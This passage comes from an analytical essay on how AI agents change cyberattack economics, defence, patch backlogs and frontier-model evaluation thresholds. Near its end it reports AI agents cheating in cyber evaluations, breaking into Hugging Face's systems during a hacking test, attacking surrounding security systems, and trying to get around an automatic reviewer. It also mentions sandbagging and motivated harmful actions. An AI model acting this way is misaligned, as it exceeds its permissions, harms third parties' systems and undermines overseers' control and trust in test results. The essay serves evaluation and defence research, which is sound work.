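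The absence of a signal matters even more when there is nothing to find. CTF designers make every task solvable, so a model that has failed 40 times can still be sure that a solution exists, but a real attacker can't. If the tasks in the earlier contest were real organisations, the attacker would have a 50% chance per attempt at half of them and no chance at the rest, so the first attempt would have a 25% chance of working. After three failures at the same organisation, the chance that the attacker can beat it at all is only about 11%, and the fourth attempt has less than a 6% chance of working. An attacker with a limited budget would then do better to move on to another organisation, even though contests reward a model for never giving up.

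Some contest successes may also come from cheating. In July 2026, AISI's *Blog* reported cheating behaviour in all of the institute's cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds the flag through a mistake in the test setup gets credit without solving the task as intended. Longer runs give a model more chances to find such a mistake, so cheating could account for some of the gain from larger budgets. A real attacker wouldn't mind how an agent got in, but a real company's network may have no equivalent mistake.

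### Noise and live defenders

Like Zero Energy, The Last Ones has no live defenders, and a model faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. This gap matters more for persistence than for skill, because a longer attack gives defenders more chances to notice it.

A larger budget lets an agent keep trying, but longer attacks are more likely to be noticed, and AISI's curves leave out that risk. As an invented example, if defenders had a 5% chance of noticing an intruder each hour, a 5-hour attack would go unnoticed about 77% of the time and a 20-hour attack about 36% of the time. A model that needs 20 hours gets the same credit in the contest as one that needs 5, but against live defenders with this detection rate it would succeed less than half as often, even if both could always finish when left alone.

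A model that needs fewer steps would be cheaper to run and harder to catch. Newer models solve CTFs with fewer tokens, so they might keep more of their lead when facing live defenders than a less efficient model with a larger budget would. This assumes that each step produces about the same amount of detectable activity, which nobody has shown.

Agents have improved less at evading detection than at breaking in. Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol and the newer GPT-6 Astra on several kinds of short tasks. Average success rose from 94% with Sol to 100% with Astra on attacking simulated networks, and from 85% to 100% on finding and exploiting flaws. On evading detection, Sol scored 51% and Astra 52%. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

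## Can defenders take the advantage away?

If agents' advantage comes from exploiting known weaknesses, defenders can remove it by fixing those weaknesses. If it comes from new skill, it should survive the repairs, because an agent that can find new ways in doesn't need the old ones. Whether the advantage shrinks as organisations make these repairs will therefore be good evidence about which explanation is right.

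Fixing known weaknesses won't be a clean test of what gives agents their advantage, because defenders have to fix almost everything before an exhaustive attacker runs out of options. Suppose an organisation has 100 known weaknesses and a 99% chance of fixing each one. The chance of fixing all of them is 0.99^100, or about 37%. An attacker who checked only a few places would probably miss whatever was left, but an agent that checks everywhere would find it. An advantage in skill may not last either, since defenders can use the same models to find new flaws and fix them before attackers do.

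### Searching before the attackers do

Defenders start with better information because they have their own source code, settings and lists of accounts, while an outsider usually has to work out what is there. They can also use AI to check a program before anyone relies on it, as New Zealand's NCSC suggests in *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*. When a software maker patches a flaw, the patch protects everyone who installs it, whereas an attacker who finds the same flaw still has to attack each victim.

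AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduces joint work with Britain's NCSC on using AI to harden systems, detect and investigate attacks, and automate part of the response. Known weaknesses should be the easiest to fix because the remedies already exist. For example, an owner can often change a default password in a minute.

### How noisy are the agents?

An agent that tries every entry point and credential leaves a record of failed logins and odd requests that few legitimate users would produce. Defenders can also set traps, such as a fake password left in a file. No honest employee has a reason to use it, so any attempt to do so is a good sign of an intruder. A careful human attacker might suspect the password is fake, but an agent that tries every credential would use it and set off an alarm.

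Noise helps defenders less when an attacker spreads the attempts across many targets. Ten thousand attempts on one company are conspicuous, but the same number spread evenly over 10,000 companies barely shows up in any one company's records. A security firm that watches many networks might still notice the pattern.

The NCSC finds today's agents easy to detect but, as Martin reports, warns that later ones may be stealthier. Attackers would have to give up some persistence to gain stealth. An agent that tries only the ten most promising of 1,000 options makes about 1% as much noise as one that tries them all, but it has to choose those ten well. Better detection could therefore make skill a larger part of the agents' advantage.

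Detection also achieves little if nobody responds in time. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), by the researcher who stopped the WannaCry worm, argues that the most common failure is a slow response to an alarm that worked. It cites CrowdStrike figures showing that in 2025 criminals took 29 minutes on average, and 27 seconds in the fastest case, to get from their first foothold to another machine or to greater privileges. Many organisations need days to investigate an alarm, agree on a response and shut the intruder out.

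MalwareTech's September article notes that these times were already falling before attackers had generative AI, and recommends hardening networks instead of buying faster alarms. It also expresses doubt that many attackers were adopting AI. The NCSC's November report has made that doubt outdated, but slow responses are a problem against any fast attacker.

### Why defenders can't automate as freely

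David Chismon of the NCSC made the best-known argument for the other side in *One does not simply defend agentically* (September 2026). It opens with security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers face technical problems and defenders face political ones.

An attacker's agent can usually tell whether an exploit worked. Chismon argued that defensive work doesn't always have a clear state of success. If a company tightens a firewall rule and no break-in follows, the rule may have stopped an attack, or nobody may have tried one.

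Mistakes also tend to hurt defenders more than attackers. A failed attack often does the attacker little harm, but defenders have to work on live systems. Martin relays Chismon's examples of a patch that takes down a company's remote-access system and a firewall rule that stops part of the business from working. Either could cause the disruption the defender wanted to prevent.

Attackers can make good use of a model that is far too unreliable for defenders. If each side's agent acts 1,000 times, an attacker's agent that fails 99% of the time still produces 10 break-ins, while a defender's agent that succeeds 99% of the time could cause 10 outages.

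Chismon concluded that a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it. He said some board members would see little difference between an attack that took down the company's IT and a botched defence that did the same. He suggested starting with low-risk uses, such as having AI summarise threat reports for human analysts. For anything riskier, the NCSC offers a framework for assessing an action's reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. The agency is also building Cyber Shield, which will use agents to find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure. Chismon acknowledged that nobody has yet worked out how to make autonomous defensive actions safe enough.

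Chismon's argument is much stronger for fixing flaws than for finding them. A defender who looks for flaws in a copy of a program gets the same clear signal as an attacker, and a mistake breaks nothing that matters. But even a simple fix can be risky. MalwareTech notes that organisations often fail to change stolen passwords because a service that depends on them might stop working. If Chismon is right, AI should speed up finding flaws much more than fixing them.

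### The repair backlog

Finding flaws has become faster. Language models found under 20% of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic test, at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

Large software makers are also issuing patches at record rates. Krebs on Security reported in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume. The Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month. These counts of released fixes don't show how many flaws remain or how many owners have installed the fixes.

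In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives companies and researchers access to its strongest models to find and fix software flaws. Anthropic also searches open-source programs itself, reports what it finds to their maintainers, who are often volunteers, and lists the findings in a public ledger. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) includes a breakdown of that ledger by Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck.

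| Status in the ledger on 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers but not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicate | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Total | 7,349 |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 of Anthropic's findings, a fix rate of only 0.6%. But maintainers have had no chance to fix most of those findings, because they are unchecked candidates that Anthropic hasn't reported to anyone.

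The number of fixes is also too low. Anthropic (2026) counts 629 reported flaws for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they replied to the report. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that VulnCheck counted only entries with the status "fixed". So roughly 400 of the 4,866 entries listed as unfixed apparently already had patches. Neither count of fixes includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco found and quietly fixed in their own products.

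Some of the 4,866 may not be flaws, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports without an independent check. Maintainers had patched about 12% of what Anthropic reported, which is much higher than VulnCheck's rate but still low.

The backlog is also growing. On 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of patches for 97 (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). The number without a known patch rose from about 1,500 to about 4,460 in just over five months, while maintainers patched about 100 a month. At that rate, they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported nothing more. The comparison is approximate because Anthropic has removed many duplicates from its totals since May.

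Anthropic says the bottleneck is the human capacity to check flaws, report them, and write and deploy patches. Outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the findings by November. They judged 94.2% of those real, and Anthropic says it has many confirmed flaws that it hasn't had the capacity to report.

In October Anthropic launched a scanner that moves the work of checking its findings to maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, examined 34 of the reports Anthropic had sent him. According to Poireault, he found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were of low severity. Experts have searched curl very thoroughly, so other projects may get better reports. But curl receives so many reports of low and medium severity that it now accepts them only in public, where attackers can read them too.

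A much smaller project has had better results. Cornelißen's team has used an AI-assisted search to report 120 flaws in 15 open-source projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. The team checks every finding and includes evidence that the maintainer can reproduce. Cornelißen is describing his own work, and the sample is small, but it suggests that maintainers fix flaws fairly readily when someone else has checked them.

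So far, attackers have made little use of the flaws Anthropic has discovered. VulnCheck tracked 442 publicly recorded flaws credited to the company and found that attackers had exploited two. This is reassuring about published flaws but less so about unpublished ones, because an attack through a flaw few people know about could easily go unnoticed. VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities and Anthropic sells the models, so both have an interest in how people read these figures.

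### What happens when both sides search harder

The relative ease of attack and defence is called the offence-defence balance. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that the term can refer to how tempting it is to attack, how much damage attacks do or how difficult they are. The paper argues that shifting the balance towards defence is more useful than deciding which side it favours.

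Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that when attackers and defenders both invest more, the growing investment can favour attackers at first and defenders later. When neither side searches much for flaws, the defender has missed most of the ones the attacker finds, but when both search very thoroughly, the defender has already found nearly every flaw the attacker can find.

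A simple model shows the effect. Suppose each side finds any given flaw with probability p, independently of the other, and defenders fix everything they find. An attacker can use a flaw only if the attacker found it and the defender didn't, which has probability

p(1 − p).

This rises until p reaches 50% and then falls. But the record of 2026 suggests that defenders don't fix everything they find. If they fix only a share r before attackers can use it, the probability becomes

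p(1 − rp).

The table applies this formula to a program with 1,000 flaws.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Flaws attackers can use if defenders fix 100% of what they find | If they fix 50% | If they fix 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 95 | 99 |
| 50% | 250 | 375 | 470 |
| 90% | 90 | 495 | 803 |
| 99% | 10 | 500 | 872 |

In this model, defenders who fix half or less of the flaws they find never gain an advantage from further searching by both sides. They need to fix a larger share as well as search more. The 12% is the share of flaws reported by Anthropic that maintainers had patched. It should rise as they work through the backlog, so the last column illustrates the risk of slow repairs and is not a forecast.

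The two sides' searches probably aren't independent either. More than a fifth of the findings in Anthropic's ledger are duplicates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as findings that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own. VulnCheck took them as a sign that other people were finding the same flaws, but under that definition they show that searches with similar models often lead to the same bug. An attacker with such a model would probably find many of those bugs too. This helps defenders who have already fixed them, because the attacker's search will turn up less that is usable, but it hurts defenders who are still working through the reports.

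*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) raises the more basic objection that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result matters only if companies invest in defence. The largest technology firms do, but many ordinary companies run custom software that nobody else will search for vulnerabilities. The eventual turn towards defence is also not a general law. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) notes that Garfinkel and Dafoe found large differences between military technologies, and that some, such as missiles, probably favour the attacker.

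### Does the supply of flaws run out?

Finding and fixing flaws helps defenders most if it leaves fewer for attackers to find. *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (Eric Rescorla, 2005) questioned whether it does. Rescorla looked at published flaws in four operating systems and found no clear evidence that people discovered fewer as the software aged. If the supply of flaws is so large that fixing some barely reduces it, attackers would probably never have found the particular flaw that a defender finds. But publishing a patch reveals that flaw to attackers before many owners have installed the fix. Rescorla therefore doubted that looking for flaws was worth the effort.

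Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Milk or Wine* (2006). They studied 15 versions of the operating system OpenBSD over seven and a half years. Of the flaws reported in that time, 62% predated the first version in the study. Reports of these old flaws became significantly less frequent, so the supply seemed to be shrinking, though slowly. Their median lifetime was at least 2.6 years. The other 38% arrived with later changes to the code. OpenBSD's developers care more than most about security, so other software might improve more slowly.

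Both studies counted only the flaws people could find with the methods of the time. The 27-year-old flaw that Claude Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD was in the code for most of the period Ozment and Schechter studied. A fall in reports can therefore mean that one search method is running out of flaws it can find, as Böhme and Falk saw with fuzzers, while a better method could still find plenty. If models keep improving, defenders may have to search the same code again with each new generation.

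AI strengthens one part of Rescorla's argument because attackers can now turn a published patch into a working attack more quickly, so installing patches slowly is more dangerous than it was in 2005. It weakens another part if similar models tend to find the same flaws, because an attacker is then more likely to find one that a defender leaves alone. Ignoring flaws is therefore a worse option than it used to be, even though publishing fixes is also riskier.

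### Where fixes arrive too late

Persistence favours defenders when they search first and their fixes reach users quickly. Companies that restrict their strongest models to approved defenders give them a head start, but it may be short, since AISI's work suggests that open models trail by four to six months. A software maker with paid staff might fix its worst flaws in that time, but open-source maintainers working at the pace recorded in Anthropic's ledger would still have most of theirs left to fix.

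Owners then have to install the fixes. The credit rating agency Moody's found that flaws which attackers are exploiting typically take three months to patch, Infosecurity Magazine reported in October 2026. Suppose an attacker checks every system for a particular flaw once a week. An owner who takes 90 days to patch will face about 13 checks, while one who takes one day has a one in seven chance of facing any. If cheaper agents let the attacker check every hour, even the faster owner will face 24 checks. How quickly owners need to patch therefore depends on how often attackers can afford to check.

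Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, has told organisations to prepare for a rush of urgent updates. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* reports that the agency wants them to start with systems that face the internet and to automate updates where they can. Automatic updates raise Chismon's problem again, because a bad patch can spread as quickly as a good one. An organisation has to choose between risking an outage from a faulty update and risking a break-in while it tests the update.

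Some machines can't be updated, often because the maker has gone out of business or stopped supporting them. Any flaw that someone finds in such a machine remains usable for as long as the machine stays in service, so more searching only adds to the flaws attackers can use. The NCSC cautions that some old technology may no longer be viable if its owners can't secure it. Until they replace it, their main protection is to keep it off the internet and limit what an intruder could reach from it.

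## What should tests of dangerous capabilities measure?

Owners of old or slowly patched systems could prepare better if they knew in advance that a new model would make attacks cheaper or more capable. AI companies look for such warnings in dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. Their safety frameworks set thresholds for these abilities and the protections a model needs once it crosses one. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, so their wording matters beyond the companies that wrote them.

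### What the thresholds cover

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for cybersecurity. A model reaches the lower one, High, if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". The framework names two ways of doing this: automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, and automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches this level.

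The higher level, Critical, requires safeguards during development as well. A model reaches it by developing zero-day exploits for many hardened systems without human help, or by carrying out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI singles out novel operations because they are unpredictable and scarce, and so "generally pose the most serious threat".

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, has one cyber threshold. A model crosses it if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Expected harm is the chance of an attack multiplied by the damage it would do, so a model could cross the threshold by making high-impact attacks either more likely or more damaging. Many small attacks might not count, because the threshold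 covers only high-impact ones.

| Threshold | Peak skill | Scale or cost |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Attacking reasonably hardened targets, or finding and exploiting useful flaws | Removing bottlenecks to scaling |
| OpenAI, Critical | Zero-day exploits for hardened systems, or novel attacks on them | Many systems, with no human help |
| Google, cyber uplift level 1 | Help with high-impact attacks | Additional expected harm at severe scale |

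None of these definitions mentions novices, although OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons does. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* does describe cyber risk partly as lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors. The *Preparedness Framework* also mentions cost, but in its test for which kinds of risk to track. The test is whether the same harm could already be caused at that scale, by that attacker or for that cost with the tools of 2021.

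Anthropic's first framework, published in 2023, also tied capability levels to protections. GovAI explains that the company committed to pausing development if it reached the next level without the required protections. The current version, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July and has sections on risk reports and their external review.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could no longer rule out that its upcoming Astra model was Critical. It had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. On 1 September it rated Astra Critical, its first model to reach that level. Much of the evidence concerned peak skill, meaning the hardest task a model can do. In expert-led assessments, for example, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them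 into working exploits.

### Harm that stays below the thresholds

A model that fails every test of peak skill could still increase the total harm from cyberattacks by making ordinary ones cheap and numerous. OpenAI counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if the economy loses hundreds of billions of dollars. If an ordinary break-in cost its victim $50,000, a figure invented for illustration, two million of them would do $100 billion of damage. The autumn campaign against 1,200 websites cost about $50 per breach, and at that price two million break-ins would cost the attackers $100 million. Attackers would probably run short of easy targets long before reaching two million, but even 200,000 break-ins would do $10 billion of damage.

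OpenAI's High threshold partly addresses this objection because it covers removing bottlenecks to scaling, which cheap agents can fairly be said to do. However, OpenAI has treated models as High since February 2026, and the only higher threshold concerns new exploits and new strategies. A future model could cut the cost of ordinary attacks to a tenth of what it is with today's High models without crossing another threshold.

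Google's framework has a similar gap. In April 2026 Google added lower "tracked" levels, including one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks that could cause significant but not severe harm, and one for models that might undermine human control. It set no such level for cyberattacks, though it says it may add more levels. A measure of how cheaply a model can carry out ordinary attacks would suit a tracked level for cyberattacks.

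OpenAI recognised in December 2025 that persistence matters, linking brute-force attacks to models' growing ability to work alone for longer, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). But the figures OpenAI gave were scores on capture-the-flag puzzles, which rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. These scores show that models were improving quickly, but they don't measure how many ordinary companies an attacker could break into for a given sum.

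### Progress on separate steps

Tests of complete, autonomous attacks can also miss progress on the individual steps. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that leading models scored near zero on the company's hardest self-contained tasks until mid-2025, then reached about 60% by late autumn. They still couldn't carry out a whole intrusion without people to set goals, coordinate the work and correct mistakes, so they would have failed a test of full autonomy both before and after the improvement.

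Suppose an attack has ten steps, and a model's chance of completing each step rises from 30% to 60%. Its chance of completing all ten on the first try rises from almost zero to 0.6%, so an evaluator who gave the improved model ten full runs would still see no success about 94% of the time. But a human attacker who took over each step the model failed would have to do only four steps on average instead of seven.

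Irregular warns that gains on narrow tasks "can accumulate into meaningful changes in real intrusion workflows" once attackers have good software to coordinate those tasks, though it doesn't say outright that autonomy tests hide progress. OpenAI's High threshold partly accounts for such gains, since a model can reach it by finding and exploiting flaws without carrying out the rest of an attack. Testing steps separately can overstate a model's ability, because each test starts the model in the right place with the information it needs. Evaluators need both kinds of test to tell whether a model lacks particular skills or can't combine them.

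### Why companies might keep the bar high

The best argument for the present thresholds is that they are meant to prevent catastrophes. OpenAI says its other protections cover many lesser harms, and that it set a high bar so that the most severe risks get enough attention. Its framework tracks only harms that people would feel immediately or could not feasibly remedy. Ordinary break-ins spread over a year may not qualify, because defenders can respond as the attacks increase.

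Crossing a threshold also triggers burdensome precautions. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training and estimates that the company's new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. OpenAI has also warned that Astra's safeguards will sometimes interrupt legitimate security work. If every model that could guess a default password needed such precautions, defenders would lose useful tools, while criminals could still download open models. Changing default passwords would probably do more good than restricting all those models.

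Another reply is that a test of peak skill with a large budget already includes persistence. Google, for example, says it tries to give models enough computing power and supporting software to represent what attackers might build. The Zero Energy runs involved many hours of trial and error. A model that can take over that kind of network can presumably also take over a carelessly defended one.

That last inference holds only for models that pass the test. If two models both fail on a hardened network, the result doesn't show whether either could break into a thousand ordinary companies, or whether one could do it for a hundredth of the price. Giving a model a large budget also tests only its persistence against one target. The argument from expense is a good reason not to impose the strictest safeguards on every model that helps with ordinary attacks, but a company can measure how much a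 model helps without restricting it. If the company published what ordinary attacks cost, defenders and insurers could prepare for an increase in attacks even when nobody could prevent it.

### What a test of persistence would report

An evaluator interested in persistence could publish six results alongside the hardest task a model solved.

| Measure | What to report |
|---|---|
| Success against budget | The share of tasks solved at each level of spending |
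| Cost per success | Total spending, including on failed attempts, divided by the number of successes |
| Breadth | The number of break-ins per $1,000 across many ordinary simulated organisations |
| Reliability | The share of tasks solved at every attempt, as well as the share solved at least once |
| Performance against defenders | The share of attacks that succeed before defenders stop them |
| Response to being blocked | How often the agent keeps probing after a refusal or an order to stop |

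McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting success against computing power. Even two points on such a curve can be informative, as OpenAI's results on SRE-Bench show. This benchmark tests whether a model can work out how a program functions without its source code. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four, according to OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra. If Sol had a 55.9% chance at every task, four independent attempts would have solved about 96%, so it must have had little or no chance at many of the tasks it failed. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% in one attempt, so on these tasks using the newer model helped much more than giving the older one three more attempts.

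Present tests most obviously lack a measure of breadth. To estimate it, evaluators would need a large set of simulated organisations with the same mixture of forgotten accounts, old machines and bad settings as real ones. They would have to base the proportions on surveys of real systems, because an agent would find far more victims if one organisation in five had a default password than if one in fifty did. Organisations that have already let AI models search their own networks, as British government departments did, could supply some of the data.

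Such a test should also show whether agents are removing the protection that smaller organisations get from the scarcity of attackers. An agent that could break into half of these organisations for $1,000 each would leave most of that protection in place, because few of them are worth $1,000 to a criminal. The same success rate at $5 each would leave much less.

Reliability matters because a score based on the best of several attempts shows what a model can do but not how consistently it does it. Suppose two models each solve 90% of tasks on a single attempt. The first always solves the same 90%, while the second has a 90% chance of solving any task. With four attempts at each task, the first model solves 90% of tasks at least once, and the same 90% all four times. The second solves nearly all tasks at least once, but only about 66% all four times. An attacker who can fail without consequences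 would prefer the second model, while one attacking a closely watched network might prefer the first if it could handle the target.

For the same reason, evaluators should report performance against active defenders separately from performance on an unwatched network. They could record how long the attack took, when defenders first noticed it, and how far the agent had got when defenders shut it out.

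### What the cost-aware study found

A July 2026 study by Kassianik and colleagues illustrates several of these measures. Their comparison of cheap and expensive models on 39 attack puzzles supported the argument about falling costs, but they also tested the models on defence. They used a public exercise from Splunk, a company whose software lets security teams search their records. The models had to search the records to answer 31 questions about a defaced website and a ransomware attack at a fictional company.

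The researchers generally capped each attempt at $2.10, then worked out how the models would have done if every attempt had stopped at $0.80. The defence figures below are shares of the available points.

| Model | Attack, $0.80 | Attack, $2.10 | Defence, $0.80 | Defence, $2.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 74.1% | 81.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 91.3% | 93.9% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 73.0% | 73.0% |

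A single score would hide how differently models respond to larger budgets and more actions. On the attack puzzles, extra money helped Opus and DeepSeek a lot but GPT-5.5 very little, because it had already solved nearly everything cheaply. DeepSeek, the cheap open model, was about 20 points ahead of Opus with the smaller budget and 12 points ahead with the larger one. Most models stopped improving after about 50 tool calls, but DeepSeek was still solving new puzzles after more than 800. The researchers concluded that on attack tasks, taking many actions can make up for the lower quality of each one.

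The extra successes were expensive, however. When DeepSeek's spending limit was raised from $0.80 to $2.10, it solved four more puzzles and the total cost rose by about $18.45. Each additional puzzle therefore cost about $4.60, compared with an average of $1.03 at the lower limit. An attacker with plenty of other targets would do better to stop early and move on, while one who wanted a particular target might pay the higher price.

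Even cost per success is easy to misread. Each model attempted every puzzle three times, and the published figures seem to be the cost of all three rounds divided by the number of puzzles solved in an average round. The Opus run cost $94.58 in total. If that covered only one round of 39 attempts, each would have cost an average of $2.43, which is more than the limit allowed. Over all 117 attempts, the average is $0.81. The cost of one successful attempt would then be about a third of the published figure, or $0.34 for DeepSeek instead of $1.03. This doesn't affect the comparison between models, but it would matter a great deal to anyone who set a threshold in dollars.

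Money and persistence helped much less on the defence questions. Opus had the highest score and used its tools only 603 times in the whole test. DeepSeek used them 4,450 times and scored 73.0%. When the researchers doubled DeepSeek's spending limit to $4.20, it used them 4,938 times and scored 73.9%. Kassianik and colleagues think the extra money often paid for more searches after the model had missed the important evidence.

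If the same were true of security work in general, attackers could get better results from a weak model by spending more, while defenders could not. But one old public exercise is thin evidence for that. Opus had little room to improve, and some of the DeepSeek runs ended early because they reached a message limit. Some models may also have seen the answers in training. Given only the questions and no access to the records, Opus still scored 50.0% and GPT-5.5 scored 54.9%.

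The study also shows that scores can differ greatly depending on whether evaluators test a model or the product a customer can use. GPT-5.6 Sol first refused 106 of its 117 attempts at the attack puzzles and solved the other 11, for a score of 9.4%. After OpenAI verified the researchers' account, Sol scored 87.2%. Claude Fable 5 refused every attempt and scored zero. Evaluators can use these low scores to judge safeguards, but can learn almost nothing from them about what the models could do for an attacker who got around those safeguards.

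Verification may not be the only reason for the change, since the researchers ran the two sets of tests at different times. Sol's defence score fell from 91.4% to 78.8% between the two sets, and nobody has explained why. Evaluators should therefore be wary of calling a model safe because it scored a few points below a threshold.

### Does the agent stop when someone blocks it?

Persistence can be a capability, such as being able to work productively for 15 hours, or a tendency, such as continuing to probe after a refusal without being asked to. Evaluators should report the two separately because they bear on different risks. Capability limits what an attacker could get from an agent. Tendencies, other than the tendency to refuse requests, matter less for misuse because a criminal will tell the agent to keep going. They matter a great deal for accidents in which an agent with a harmless task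 breaks into someone's system.

OpenAI built a test of this tendency after agents taking a hacking evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The test gave models very hard tasks in a simulated environment, with a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. OpenAI reported on 1 September that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attempted this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. The launch announcement two days later gave rates of 48% for Sol and zero for Astra.

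Another OpenAI test begins just after an automatic reviewer has blocked one of the model's actions. The model passes if it stops or looks for a safer alternative, and fails if it tries a similar command or exploits a weakness in the reviewer's settings. Astra never tried to get around the reviewer.

Astra was therefore much better than Sol at hacking but much less likely to do it without permission. A single score for "persistence" would combine these two changes and make both harder to see.

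If a model makes no attempts in 100 tests, that is encouraging, but its true rate of attempts could still be as high as about 3%, which would produce many incidents across millions of tasks. A model might also behave better when it can tell that it is being tested. OpenAI's framework lists this problem, known as sandbagging, among the risks the company is still researching.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) draws a similar distinction. It attributes incidents during security tests of the company's models partly to poor operational security, and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. A test that recorded only whether the models could break into a system would have missed both tendencies.

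### Expense, short-lived tests and falling prices

Some of these measurements are cheap. Each attack run in the cost-aware study included up to 117 attempts and cost less than $100 in model fees. Rare successes on hard targets are much more expensive to measure. An evaluator needs about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success from a model that succeeds 1% of the time. Those runs would cost about $50,000 at $168 each, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy. For a success rate of 0.1%, the total would be about $500,000.

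Active defenders would add to the cost of testing, since twelve runs of about 15 hours would require 180 hours of monitoring. A security team that had seen the first few attacks would also be better prepared for the rest. Evaluators could use an automated defender to save money and keep conditions the same across runs, but the results would then depend on how good that defender was.

Hard tests also become easy quickly. Irregular reports that the best score on Cybench, the collection of attack puzzles used in the cost-aware study, rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. AISI and its partner spent five months on Zero Energy, and two models had solved it by the time AISI published the results. A test can overstate a model's ability well before any model gets full marks. Sol scored 78.5% on the original ExploitBench but 5.5% on the version that OpenAI rebuilt with recent flaws.

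Measures of persistence may stay useful for longer. Success rates on Zero Energy no longer distinguish the two Astra models, for example, but time and cost still do. Evaluators could keep using a solved range to compare cost, speed and noise, as long as the models hadn't learned its layout in training.

Results from tests that measure the cost of an attack can go out of date as prices fall, a problem that tests of peak skill mostly avoid. Suppose a company decides that a model needs extra safeguards if it can break into a typical small business for less than $100. A new model costs $1,000 per break-in, so the company releases it without the extra safeguards. If the price of running the model then halves every six months, it will cross the threshold in about 20 months without any change to the model. The company would have to keep checking models it had already released, and it could do nothing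 about an open model that people had already downloaded.

If evaluators publish the number of tokens and tool uses as well as the cost in dollars, anyone can recalculate the cost when prices change, without running the test again. Evaluators would still need to repeat the test occasionally, because better supporting software can reduce the number of tokens a model needs.

The measured risk also depends on the baseline. When Google decides whether the remaining risk from a model is acceptable, it considers what other public models can already do. This is reasonable for a single release, since withholding a model achieves little if attackers have an equally good alternative. But if five successive releases from different companies each cut the cost of a break-in by 40%, each could seem to add little risk, though together they would cut the cost by 92%. OpenAI uses a fixed baseline, the tools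 available in 2021, to decide which risks to track. A fixed baseline would show the whole reduction, but not which company was responsible.
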